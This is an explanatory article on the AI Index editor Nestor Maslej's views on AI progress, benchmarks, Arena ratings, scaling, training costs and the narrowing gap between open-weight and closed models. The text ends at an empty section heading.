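# Nestor Maslej's views on AI progress, scaling and US–China competition

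## Who is Nestor Maslej, and what does the AI Index measure?

Nestor Maslej is a Canadian researcher who edited the 2023 through 2025 editions of the AI Index, an annual statistical report on artificial intelligence. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) publishes the report, which covers research output, the performance of AI models, investment, jobs, education, legislation and public opinion. Maslej also managed the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, HAI's ranking of countries by the strength of their AI sectors. According to the OECD's short biography, *Nestor Maslej*, he briefed American policymakers and testified before the Canadian and Italian parliaments. He expressed his views on the pace of AI progress, the value of more computing power and competition between the United States and China mostly in interviews about the Index.

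Maslej came to AI from the social sciences. Rise of AI's *Nestor Maslej*, a speaker biography, lists a Harvard degree in social studies (2017), an Oxford master's in comparative government (2021) and work as an analyst at Toronto start-ups. In *Measuring and Visualizing AI (grounding decisions in data with Nestor Maslej)*, an episode of the Policy Prompt podcast recorded on 31 January 2025, he said that he had studied economic development as an undergraduate, with a thesis on Eastern Europe. He turned to technology during his master's, partly because he was unhappy with his own relationship to social media. The podcast is produced by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank where he is also a fellow. He joined Stanford about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. When he emailed policymakers in those early months to offer a briefing, they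 replied that they had other things to worry about. After the release, some of them wrote back to ask for it.

Maslej was a research associate on Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), which lists him as second author and Daniel Zhang as editor in chief. By the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), he was research manager, editor in chief and first author. He is also the first of fourteen authors on the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), and the interviewer in Gradient Flow's *An In-Depth Look at the Stanford AI Index Report* introduces him as editor in chief of the 2025 edition. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Sha Sajadieh as editor in chief and the first of 23 authors. Maslej is eighth, an affiliated researcher who contributed to five of the nine chapters. Stanford HAI's current staff page, *People of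 AI Index*, gives his title as research assistant, which describes only his role at the Index.

### Where the numbers come from

The Index began in 2017 as an offshoot of the One Hundred Year Study on AI. A steering committee of academics and industry figures leads it, and a small staff compiles the report. When Stanford HAI (2026) announced six new committee members in January, the co-chairs were Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International. Some committee members have come from companies whose products the report compares. Jack Clark, a co-chair from 2019 to 2024, co-founded Anthropic, and James Manyika is a senior vice president at Google. HAI describes the Index as independent, but given these ties, the source line under each chart is still worth checking.

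Most of the data come from outside Stanford. Suppliers for the 2026 edition included Lightcast and LinkedIn, which hold data on job postings and careers; GitHub, a software platform; Quid, an analytics firm; and McKinsey, a consultancy that surveys businesses about their use of AI. The staff add some analysis of their own. In *2023 AI Index*, an article on that year's edition, Maslej (2023) mentioned new work on the training costs and countries of origin of large models, and a count of AI laws that had grown from 25 countries to 127. He acknowledged to Policy Prompt that the sources are thinner for North Korea or Russia than for the United States, and that a count of models based mostly on Western reports could miss some. He thought the figures on scientific publications were more representative internationally.

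That caveat applies to one of the Index's best-known statistics, the number of notable models each country produces. The Index team counts models from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch's staff choose the entries by hand, picking models they consider noteworthy because they advanced the state of the art, had historical significance or drew many citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not exhaustive. The Index counts a model for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a paper with American and Chinese authors adds one model to each country's total. Epoch also keeps adding older models, so the figure for a given year can change from one edition to the next.

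Epoch also supplies estimates of training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Many companies no longer disclose this figure, so Epoch's researchers estimate it from the hardware and how the developer used it, or from the model's design and the quantity of training data. Where neither method is possible, they can infer it from the model's test scores, which would make any comparison of that model's compute with its performance partly circular.

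### Benchmarks and open weights

The Index team relies heavily on benchmarks to track what models can do. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring and comparing models. Maslej explained their origin to Policy Prompt with an example from about a decade earlier, when researchers needed to know whether a program could tell a picture of a cat from one of a dog. ImageNet, a collection of labelled images created by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, gave them a common test. Harder tests in other fields followed. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score too high for it to separate them, and then look for a new one.

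To put very different tests on a single chart, the team expresses the best model's result each year as a percentage of a human baseline for that task, so 105% means a result 5% better than the baseline. The scores come from leaderboards, public repositories and company announcements, and Stanford HAI states in the 2026 edition that the team assumes company-reported results are accurate. Maslej also has reservations about the tests' relevance, because a score of 95% on school mathematics is of little use to a firm that does no school mathematics. He thinks skills such as negotiating, or knowing when to send an email, are very hard to capture in such tests.

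Many of the Index's comparisons are between open-weight and closed models. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. If the developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers typically use the model through an API, a software connection to the developer's servers. Epoch's categories also distinguish unrestricted weights from those offered only for certain uses or only for noncommercial use. A developer can publish weights without publishing what was used to produce them, such as the training code. Of 102 notable models from 2025, developers released open-source training code for four and withheld the code for 81.

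### How to read an Arena score

The Index draws on ratings from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, to compare leading models, including American models with Chinese ones. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one. The site computes each model's rating from many such votes. The ratings therefore measure which answers people prefer, and people can prefer a wrong answer.

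The method comes from chess. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the research group that started the site adopted the Elo system, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. If model A leads model B by *d* points, then

expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. Dividing 1 by 1.56 gives 0.64, so the leading model should win about 64% of the votes, compared with 50% if the ratings were equal.

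| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 25 | 53.6% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

At first LMSYS adjusted the ratings after every vote. In December 2023, *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates all the ratings together from the recorded votes. The switch did not change what a gap between two ratings means.

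Only the gap in points between two ratings has a fixed meaning. Arena explains that its staff multiply the underlying coefficients by 400 and add 1000 to bring them into the range familiar from chess, and calls this step "purely cosmetic". Adding a different number would leave every predicted vote the same but change the percentage difference between two ratings.

The 2026 edition reports that in March 2026 the top closed model on Arena, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top open-weight model, GLM-5, had 1,454. The 49-point lead implies that Claude would win about 57% of votes between the two. Stanford HAI gives the lead as 3.4% in one passage and 3.3% in another, depending on whether 49 is divided by the lower rating or the higher. But both percentages depend on the 1,000 points that Arena adds to each model's coefficient. Without those points, the ratings would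 be 503 and 454, and the same lead would be almost 11%. If Arena added 2,000 points instead, it would be 2%. Calling 20 degrees Celsius twice as warm as 10 is the same mistake, because the zero point of that scale is also arbitrary.

The Index expressed rating gaps as percentages before Maslej became its editor. In the 2022 edition, Stanford HAI reported that the best chess program exceeded Magnus Carlsen's top rating by 24%. Carlsen's peak was 2882, so 24% is roughly 690 points. If the two ratings share a scale, the program should take about 98% of the points in a match, which few readers would guess from the percentage. Similar percentages recur in the Index and in Maslej's interviews, and it is safer to convert them back into rating points and expected votes.

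### Narratives, data and forecasts

Maslej says he collects these figures because people form strong opinions about AI with little to check them against. He told Policy Prompt that when the Index began, there were many narratives about what AI could do but little quantitative data on how fast it was improving or how seriously businesses took it. He thought this was still true in 2025. The week of the interview, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had set off a sharp fall in share prices, followed by a partial recovery. He saw these swings as driven by narrative and emotion, and said "we need to ground these takes in some data."

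Maslej hears different views of AI from different audiences. Business leaders want to know whether AI will turn out like cryptocurrency, with hype followed by a slump. Policymakers mostly accept that they need the technology and ask how to make it safe and reliable. He finds fear among the general public in Canada and the United States. The surveys in the Index show more pessimism in those countries, and in Germany and France, than in Indonesia, Mexico or Malaysia. Maslej suggested that people in richer countries, many of them in office and service jobs, feel they have more to lose, but he also said that he had not seen a good hypothesis for the pattern.

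Maslej is wary of forecasts. When asked about energy and the future of AI, he recalled a Stanford computer scientist who said artificial general intelligence would take between five and 500 years. Maslej advises making the best guess possible and revising it as events unfold.

His example was the March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He said that, in hindsight, "that was a call that perhaps came too soon", and that some signatories, whom he did not name, had since wondered whether they had been hasty. He did not argue that the fears in the letter were baseless, and he offered no measure of when a pause would be timely, so this is his personal judgment about timing rather than a finding of the Index. He was partly concerned about the harm a wrong prediction can do once it becomes law. He said bold claims on social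 media are fun, but the stakes for businesses were much higher with SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. The argument is reasonable, but if people predict AI badly, they may also be wrong to expect that they will have time to act later.

Maslej does make some predictions. In the same conversation, he would not guess whose AI organisations would be using, but he was willing to bet that AI would be everywhere within five or ten years. He warned that organisations that put off adopting it would have to do so a decade later on much worse terms.

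### Whose statement is it?

Maslej's name often appears beside statements that other people made. One example is *AI Index Report 2024 Reveals Accelerating Activity* (2024), a notice from NISO, an American standards body for publishers and libraries. It reprints the main takeaways of the 2024 edition, including one that AI is speeding up scientific progress. That edition has fourteen named authors, so the takeaway is a joint statement. The notice also excerpts an article by Maslej, the editor-in-chief, who writes that "in 2023 the technology accelerated". A reader can fairly take that as his own view at the time. In the same excerpt, he quotes an observation by Vanessa Parli, HAI's director of research programs, about models that can handle more kinds of task.

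The 2023 AI Index, which Maslej edited, opens with a message predicting that AI will continue to improve. Jack Clark and Raymond Perrault signed the message, so the prediction is not necessarily Maslej's.

His interviews differ in how closely they preserve his words. The Policy Prompt transcript keeps his hesitations and digressions, so it can be quoted. Gradient Flow calls its interview "heavily edited", so it conveys his points fairly well but is a poor guide to his phrasing. For example, it gives the lead of closed over open-weight models on Arena in percentage points, a unit that does not fit ratings, and readers cannot tell whether Maslej or the editor chose it.

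The 2026 edition is the easiest to misattribute to Maslej, because its first takeaway addresses a question interviewers often ask him: "AI capability is not plateauing. It is accelerating". Maslej contributed to the technical performance chapter, but Sajadieh edited the report and 23 people are named as its authors. The quote is evidence of what the Index team concluded in April 2026, but Maslej's own view has to come from his own statements.

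## Does he think AI progress is speeding up or levelling off?

Since 2024, Maslej has repeatedly said that AI models have been improving very quickly, but he does not predict how long this will last. When he spoke to Policy Prompt in January 2025, he treated it as an open question whether scaling would keep working. By then he was also more interested in whether businesses would find good uses for the models than in how much better the models would get.

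One of the main takeaways of the 2023 edition was that year-on-year improvement on many benchmarks had become marginal. Small gains on old tests could not show whether progress itself had slowed, because a model that already answers 95% of the questions correctly can gain at most five percentage points. The Index team also found that models were saturating benchmarks faster than before, and noted that researchers were releasing broader collections of tests, such as BIG-bench and HELM.

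In an April 2024 *Nature* article, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted in part, Maslej said, "The pace of gain has been startlingly rapid." He said that a decade earlier a benchmark would serve researchers for five to ten years, but now often became irrelevant within a few.

### Large gains on new tests

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives one-year gains on three benchmarks that researchers introduced in 2023 to challenge the best models. The table lists these gains alongside the scores from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

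| Benchmark | What the model must do | Gain from 2023 to 2024 | Top score in the 2026 edition | Human expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Answer college-level questions that combine text with diagrams, charts or tables | 18.8 points | 88.2% | 88.6% |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions, choosing between very similar options | 48.9 points | 93% | 81.2% |
| SWE-bench | Fix real faults in software, given the code and a description of the problem | 67.3 points (4.4% to 71.7%) | 76.8% | Not given |

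These gains are large partly because the tests were new. Researchers design a benchmark so that current models do badly on it, which leaves plenty of room to improve, but that room runs out as scores rise. The best GPQA score rose by almost 49 points to reach 87.7% in late 2024, then by only about five points to reach 93% in 2025. However, models had only 12.3 points left to gain, and the smaller rise still cut the share of wrong answers by more than two-fifths.

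The 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's report gives two sets of SWE-bench figures that could lead readers to opposite conclusions. One rises from 71.7% in 2024 to 76.8% in February 2026, which looks like a levelling off. The other rises from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025, which looks like a leap, but these are percentages of a human baseline, not of problems solved. The 76.8% also comes from a leaderboard that runs every model with the same agent software on SWE-bench Verified, a version whose problems people have checked, whereas a company can choose a setup that suits its own model. The report's co-chairs acknowledge that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

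Sajadieh's team wrote in the 2026 edition that capability "is not plateauing", and had good evidence for it. The evidence includes two tests of agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions, often with other software, instead of only answering a question. On Terminal-Bench, which covers developers' chores such as compiling code and setting up servers, the top score rose from 20% to 77.3% in about a year. On OSWorld, which covers ordinary computer tasks, the top score rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%. Computer science students score about 72%.

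The team's further claim that capability is accelerating is harder to establish. Showing acceleration requires two successive gains on the same scale, the second larger than the first, and Terminal-Bench was too new to have an earlier gain for comparison. Researchers also keep replacing the tests, so the Index has no fixed scale for comparing progress in 2023 with progress in 2025. The evidence better supports Maslej's more modest claim that gains have been rapid and tests quickly stop being useful.

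### Long tasks and the hardest tests of 2025

In 2025, Maslej pointed to task length as one clear limit on AI. RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, compares AI agents with human experts on complex research tasks under the same time limit. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours.

He included this result in Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025*, a summary under his byline, and made the same point to Gradient Flow. Agents already matched experts at some narrower jobs, such as writing specialised code for graphics processors, and did them faster and more cheaply.

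The 32-hour result is for agents from 2024, and agents have improved a great deal since. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* reported that some software tasks that may take people weeks seemed to be within reach of AI. These tasks are specified very precisely, so a system can keep checking and improving its work. Epoch's writer suspected that the hardest software projects might still be beyond the models, and suggested testing them on writing a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) as good as the ones people commonly use.

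Maslej also named some tests that were still hard for good models in 2025. One was FrontierMath, a collection of original problems by expert mathematicians. AI systems could then solve 2% of the problems. Its hardest section, Tier 4, stayed hard only slightly longer than the rest. The best model solved 31.3% of Tier 4 at the end of 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced 98% for *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's exact figure, as reprinted by the software company Vellum, was 97.6%, which would mean that the model missed one of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private.

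The two Tier 4 scores are not strictly comparable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. Even if all 19 had been impossible to answer correctly before the update, a perfect model would have scored about 62%, twice the best result of 2025, so the corrections explain only part of the rise. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of it, but that cannot fully explain the rise either, because Fable 5.1, from its competitor Anthropic, scored 87.8% in OpenAI's table.

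Researchers have again responded to saturation with a harder test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered important and difficult. A model has up to 72 hours and $300 of computing per problem, and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the first results, on 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five.

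A score of 3% on this test isn't directly comparable to the 2% of early 2025. The earlier problems had known answers that specialists could work out in hours or days, whereas no mathematician had solved any of the Erdős problems. The Lean requirement also adds a lot of work. Formalising an 18-page proof of another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of code.

The other test Maslej singled out was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions across dozens of academic subjects. Models were already scoring above 90% on popular benchmarks, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) noted in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. On the new exam, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% at first, and its stronger o1 model scored 8% (University of Sydney, *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam*, 2026). The top score in the Index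 rose from 8.8% in the 2025 edition to 38.3% by the end of 2025. The 38.3% figure predates GPT-6 Astra, and after the collapse of Tier 4 it is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 would score.

### What the scores measure

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) responded to the headline of the 2024 *Nature* article containing Maslej's comment, which claimed that AI now beats humans at basic tasks, in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*. She agreed that AI had made astounding progress, but objected that researchers name benchmarks after general abilities, such as reading comprehension, in the hope that the tests measure them. A model can beat people on a test called reading comprehension without understanding text better than they do.

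Mitchell gave four reasons why scores can mislead. First, a model may have seen the questions and answers in training, a problem known as contamination, and outsiders cannot check when a developer keeps its training data secret. Second, the model may have seen many similar questions and be matching their patterns instead of reasoning more generally. Third, it sometimes finds a shortcut, as when a system for detecting skin cancer relied partly on the rulers that appeared more often in photographs of malignant tumours. Fourth, a test that predicts how people will perform in the real world may not do so for a machine. The University of Sydney article gives the example of the bar exam, which is a reasonable guide to whether a student will make a competent lawyer because it was designed for humans.

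Most of these objections concern how capable the models are, and they are weaker against the claim that models are improving fast. If a test overstates models' ability by about the same amount each year, the gains are still real. Contamination is an exception, because copies of a test can spread online as it ages and raise scores without any gain in ability. But it cannot explain the Erdős results, since nobody had a solution for a model to memorise.

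Mitchell wanted researchers to vary the wording and the underlying ideas of test questions to see whether the scores held up. In one study cited in the 2026 edition, GPT-5 solved 21 of 45 block-stacking problems in their normal form, but only 12 when researchers scrambled the descriptions. DeepSeek's R1 fell from 19 to three, while a conventional planning program solved 28 either way. In another, models trained on 5,000 artificial pictures of clocks got better at reading familiar styles of clock but still failed on photographs of real ones.

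Maslej also has doubts about benchmarks, but his are about how much of human intelligence they cover. He told Policy Prompt that the best systems could probably beat most people, if not everyone, at competition mathematics or advanced reading comprehension, which is close to the inference Mitchell had warned against nine months earlier. But he thought such tests missed business skills, as well as abilities like cracking an egg, eating a sandwich and putting up a building. He said people do not usually think of construction workers as doing intelligent work, but their work takes a kind of intelligence that AI has not captured. He thought AI was still very far from much of what people can do.

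The 2026 edition supports his point about physical skills. Robots succeeded at 89.4% of tasks in one software simulation but at only 12% of real household tasks. Driving is an exception, where Waymo's driverless cars make about 450,000 trips a week.

His point about business skills has weakened, because researchers have begun to test some of them. One benchmark tests agents on the work of a junior financial analyst, and the best agent scored 63.3% in early 2026. Maslej had also told Gradient Flow that models had difficulty operating software through windows and menus. OSWorld tests this skill, and models have since come close to the students' score on it. Negotiation and good timing, two of his other examples, are still much harder to score.

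### Why he thinks use matters more

Maslej said that people often ask him when agents will arrive and how much better the technology will get. He answered that it will of course improve, "but in some ways that's not really the point." He wanted to know whether businesses would use AI and become more productive as a result. Five or six models were close together on the leaderboards, and he thought a slightly better score would not decide which one businesses chose. A law firm needs accurate answers and citations, while a company with a customer chatbot may prefer a cheaper model that is right slightly less often.

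Maslej compared AI to electricity. Owners of steam-powered factories had to redesign the way their factories worked to benefit from electric power. Similarly, he saw AI as a source of power that still needed "better wiring", meaning applications and working methods that fit each business, rather than as a finished product like a refrigerator. He thought the chatbot was probably not the best form for AI. He used chatbots for copy-editing and ideas, but found that much of his other work would need a purpose-built app.

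This is why he expects a delay before AI raises productivity broadly. He said that new technologies have typically taken 10, 15 or 20 years to do so, and he told Gradient Flow that a decade or more was common. He did not say when the count begins for AI, but counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put the broad gains between 2032 and 2042. He based this expectation on the history of earlier technologies, not on measurements by the Index. In the meantime, he advised companies to start with small, specific uses.

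Adoption figures alone don't show whether he is right. The share of organisations using AI rose from 55% in 2023 to 78% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, but an organisation counts as a user if it uses AI in just one business function. Maslej attributed part of the rise to marketing and fashion. He thought small experiments showed productivity gains, but businesses had not yet learned to get them reliably.

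Some effects have come sooner than the comparison with electricity would suggest. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reported productivity gains in many of the fields where entry-level employment was starting to fall. Employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had dropped by nearly 20% since 2024, while it grew among their older colleagues. In 2025 Maslej had noted that 31% of executives expected AI to shrink their workforce within three years, down from 43%, and he saw this as a shift towards helping workers instead of replacing them. By 2026, companies surveyed planned larger job cuts than they had recently made.

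A few occupations could gain from AI long before the whole economy does. But the comparison with electricity has a weakness. AI agents can write software and operate programs that companies already have, so they can do some of the work of fitting AI into a business, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign its factory. If agents keep getting better at this work, they could shorten the delay that Maslej expects.

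## Does he think more computing power still brings better models and a lasting lead?

In January 2025, Maslej thought that scaling had produced most of the recent progress in AI and that the leading companies would continue it, but he did not predict whether it would keep working. He also doubted that scaling had given any company a secure lead. A firm little more than a year old had nearly caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the best open-weight models were close behind the best closed ones.

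Scaling means training models with more compute, data and parameters. Maslej told Policy Prompt that it began soon after researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017. They found that the same design gave better models if they trained it on more data, and companies spent the next five or six years doing so. He acknowledged some design improvements, "but it's really a story of scaling."

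Maslej expected companies to keep scaling because it had worked so far and because none of them wanted to fall behind. A firm like Google, he said, could not afford to lose even 5 or 10% of its advertising revenue to a rival's search chatbot. Fear of rivals would keep companies spending even if returns shrank, so heavy spending is weak evidence that scaling still works.

### Airliners, brains and breakthroughs

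Maslej's first reason for doubt was a comparison with aviation. Airliners got faster through the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s, and some people were so excited that they booked flights to the moon. Speeds have hardly changed since the 1970s. He thought AI might also improve rapidly and then level off.

His second reason was that the brain learns far more efficiently. He said AI systems are trained on billions of times more text than a person sees in a lifetime, yet sometimes make reasoning errors that a ten-year-old would not. "Billions" is much too high, as the ratio is in the tens of thousands. According to Stanford HAI, Meta trained its Llama 3.3 model on roughly 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), while someone who takes in 20,000 words a day for 60 years gets through about 440 million words.

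That is still an enormous difference, and so is the difference in power use. The largest training runs in the 2026 edition drew more than 100 million watts, while a brain uses about 20. But a developer can train a model once and run copies of it for millions of people, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning.

Maslej concluded that there was probably a better way to build AI. He did not know what it was and thought nobody could say when someone would find it. He doubted that the inventors of the transformer had expected it to dominate the field for so long. He also wondered whether secrecy would slow the next discovery. Earlier researchers had shared their breakthroughs, but OpenAI and Google no longer published how they improved their models.

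The Index has some evidence of this secrecy. Companies working without outside partners wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022, but only 7 of the top 100 from 2023. It is less clear that secrecy slows progress, since DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model four months after OpenAI released its first ones in September 2024.

### What has happened since

So far, AI models have kept improving as developers have used more computing power to train them. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

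A reasoning model works through a problem step by step before it answers, so it uses extra computing power on every question. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, scored 74.4%, while the company's earlier GPT-4o scored 9.3%. But Stanford HAI also reported that o1 cost nearly six times as much to use as GPT-4o and was 30 times slower.

Epoch finds that training compute has grown at a steady rate since 2020, so that growth alone cannot explain why capability has risen more than twice as fast with reasoning models. Much of the faster progress came from a new method, although it also needs a lot of computing power. The method is a smaller change than the new architecture Maslej had in mind, but it supports his view that progress does not come only from larger training runs.

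Better methods may not reduce the need for compute, though. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that do little for small training runs, or even make them worse, but help more as runs grow. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run with 100,000 times as much compute four times as efficient. If many improvements are like this, only companies that can afford very large runs will get the full benefit.

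If AI levels off as airliners did, cost is the most likely reason. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound, but it was too expensive for most routes. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance as the year before. Together these explain the fivefold annual growth in compute, so most of that growth comes from higher spending.

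Epoch expects these trends to continue through 2030, but that is hard to believe for cost. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra cost an estimated $192 million to train in 2023. If that cost grew 3.5-fold a year, a frontier model would cost about $8 billion by the end of 2026, $100 billion by the end of 2028 and more than $1 trillion, a few per cent of annual US output, by the end of 2030. Chip supply is also growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so these runs need a larger share of the chips each year.

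### Will the training data run out?

Maslej described scaling mainly as adding data, so a data shortage would be a serious problem for scaling. He told Gradient Flow that researchers were 80% confident that the supply of good, accessible training data would run out between 2026 and 2032. More websites were also blocking the programs that collect their text.

The projection comes from Epoch AI. Its researchers estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, 34 times what Meta used for Llama 3.3, and that training datasets double every eight months. At that rate, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would grow to the size of the indexed web by about 2028.

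Epoch had expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. Its researchers moved the date later after new studies showed that carefully filtered web pages work better than hand-picked collections, and that developers can train on the same text more than once. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reported that some leading researchers thought the supply had already run out, which they called "peak data".

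One possible remedy is synthetic data, which AI models generate. Maslej said adding it to real text did little for general language models, and using it instead of real text made them noticeably worse. He thought it was more useful in health and science, where real data is scarce. The 2026 edition gives a similarly cautious assessment of synthetic data in the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of general text. But synthetic data has proved useful in later stages, including for improving reasoning, so a shortage of human writing might not limit reasoning models as much.

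Developers can also choose their data more carefully. Stanford HAI's example is Olmo 3.1 Think, a model with 32 billion parameters that performs comparably on several tests to xAI's Grok 4, which has about 3 trillion. "Comparably" overstates Olmo's performance on the one test shown in the report's chart, a mathematics competition on which Olmo 3 scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%, but the result is still impressive for a model so much smaller.

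### More expensive to train, cheaper to use

Maslej described two cost trends that seem to contradict each other. The best models were becoming more expensive to train, while models slightly behind them were becoming much cheaper to train and run. Stanford HAI published these estimates of training costs, made with Epoch AI from the rental price of the computers:

| Model | Year | Estimated training cost |
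|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | $670 |
| RoBERTa Large | 2019 | $160,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $79 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | $192 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | $170 million |

Training costs appear to level off in 2024 only because companies had stopped publishing the details Epoch needs to estimate them. Llama 3.1 was one of the few new models whose cost it could estimate. Training compute for notable models was still doubling about every five months. In July 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said training runs costing around $1 billion were already under way.

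The second trend is the falling cost of inference, or running a trained model. The Index team tracked the price of the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5's score of 64.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a factor of about 286.

Stanford HAI says this took about 18 months, and Maslej repeated the figure in his April 2025 summary, but the two dates are 23 months apart. A 286-fold fall in prices over 23 months is about 19-fold a year, compared with 43-fold a year over 18 months. Both rates are very fast, but neither applies to every task. Epoch's estimates range from nine-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

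Smaller models are part of the reason for the fall. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. Two years later, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini did it with 3.8 billion, 142 times fewer. But 60% on one multiple-choice test is a low bar, so the result doesn't show that Phi-3-mini matches PaLM at everything. Training didn't necessarily become 142 times cheaper either, because developers often train small models on far more text to make them good for their size. That saves money when people use the model, but uses up the supply of data sooner.

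Customers' bills may not fall as fast as these prices. In early 2025, o1 cost $60 per million output tokens, so a business that wanted the newest abilities still paid a lot. Cheaper models also encourage people to use AI more. When a host of Policy Prompt asked about the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it, Maslej said he expected something similar with AI. He advised businesses to work out whether a reasoning model was worth its price, for example by comparing a coding assistant with a junior developer.

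### Why the leaders have less of a lead

The falling prices show that an ability can be expensive when it first appears and cheap a year or two later, which makes it hard for the company that developed it to stay ahead. Maslej's favourite example was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He considered its Grok-2 model one of the most interesting results of 2024 because it scored almost as well as the leading models, although xAI was only about a year old (17 months by the Index's dates).

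The newcomer still needed a lot of money, as Epoch estimates that Grok-2 cost $107 million to train. Maslej also mentioned two companies, Inflection and Germany's Aleph Alpha, that had dropped out of the race because they could not keep up. So the leaders' knowledge did not protect them from competition, but the cost of training kept most competitors out.

Stanford HAI says leading models are showing "convergence", meaning that the gaps between them are narrowing, and measures this with Arena ratings. The table converts the percentage gaps into the share of votes the higher-rated model should win. The earlier figures assume a top rating of about 1,250.

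| Gap on Arena | 2024 edition or January 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First and tenth models | 11.9% (68% of votes) | 5.4% (60%) |
| Top two models | 4.9% (58%) | 0.7% (51%) |
| Best closed and best open-weight models | 8.0% (63%) | 1.7% (53%) |

The models converged, but the percentages make the change look larger than it was. The tenth-ranked model was already winning about a third of its votes against the top model, and a year later the model in tenth place was winning about two-fifths.

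The gap between the leading companies narrowed again over the following year. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other, so the first-ranked model should win only about 53% of votes against the fourth. A year earlier, the top four companies were spread over 97 points.

Meta spent heavily on training but still fell behind. Maslej had described Meta's decision to give away its Llama models as an almost "scorched earth" strategy. He thought Mark Zuckerberg might be hoping that businesses would build on Meta's models and that rivals who depended on selling theirs would fail. But by March 2026, Meta's best model was 168 points behind the leader, which implies that it would win only 28% of votes between the two.

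### Are open-weight models still catching up?

Maslej was surprised by how quickly open-weight models had improved. On Arena, the best one was only 23 points behind the best closed model in February 2025. For the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI used ratings adjusted for the style of the answers, so its figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. In the new series, the gap fell from 174 points in May 2023 to seven in August 2024, then widened to 49 points, or 3.3%, by March 2026.

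The widening does not mean that Maslej was wrong in January 2025. The following month, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 was within five points of the top American model. But the gap changes with each major release, and he spoke when it was unusually small.

Later comparisons often measure the gap in time, by how long ago the best closed models had the score that the best open-weight model has now. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average of about four months, and reports that in September the best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model was about twice as far behind in cybersecurity.

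### Do similar scores mean similar ability?

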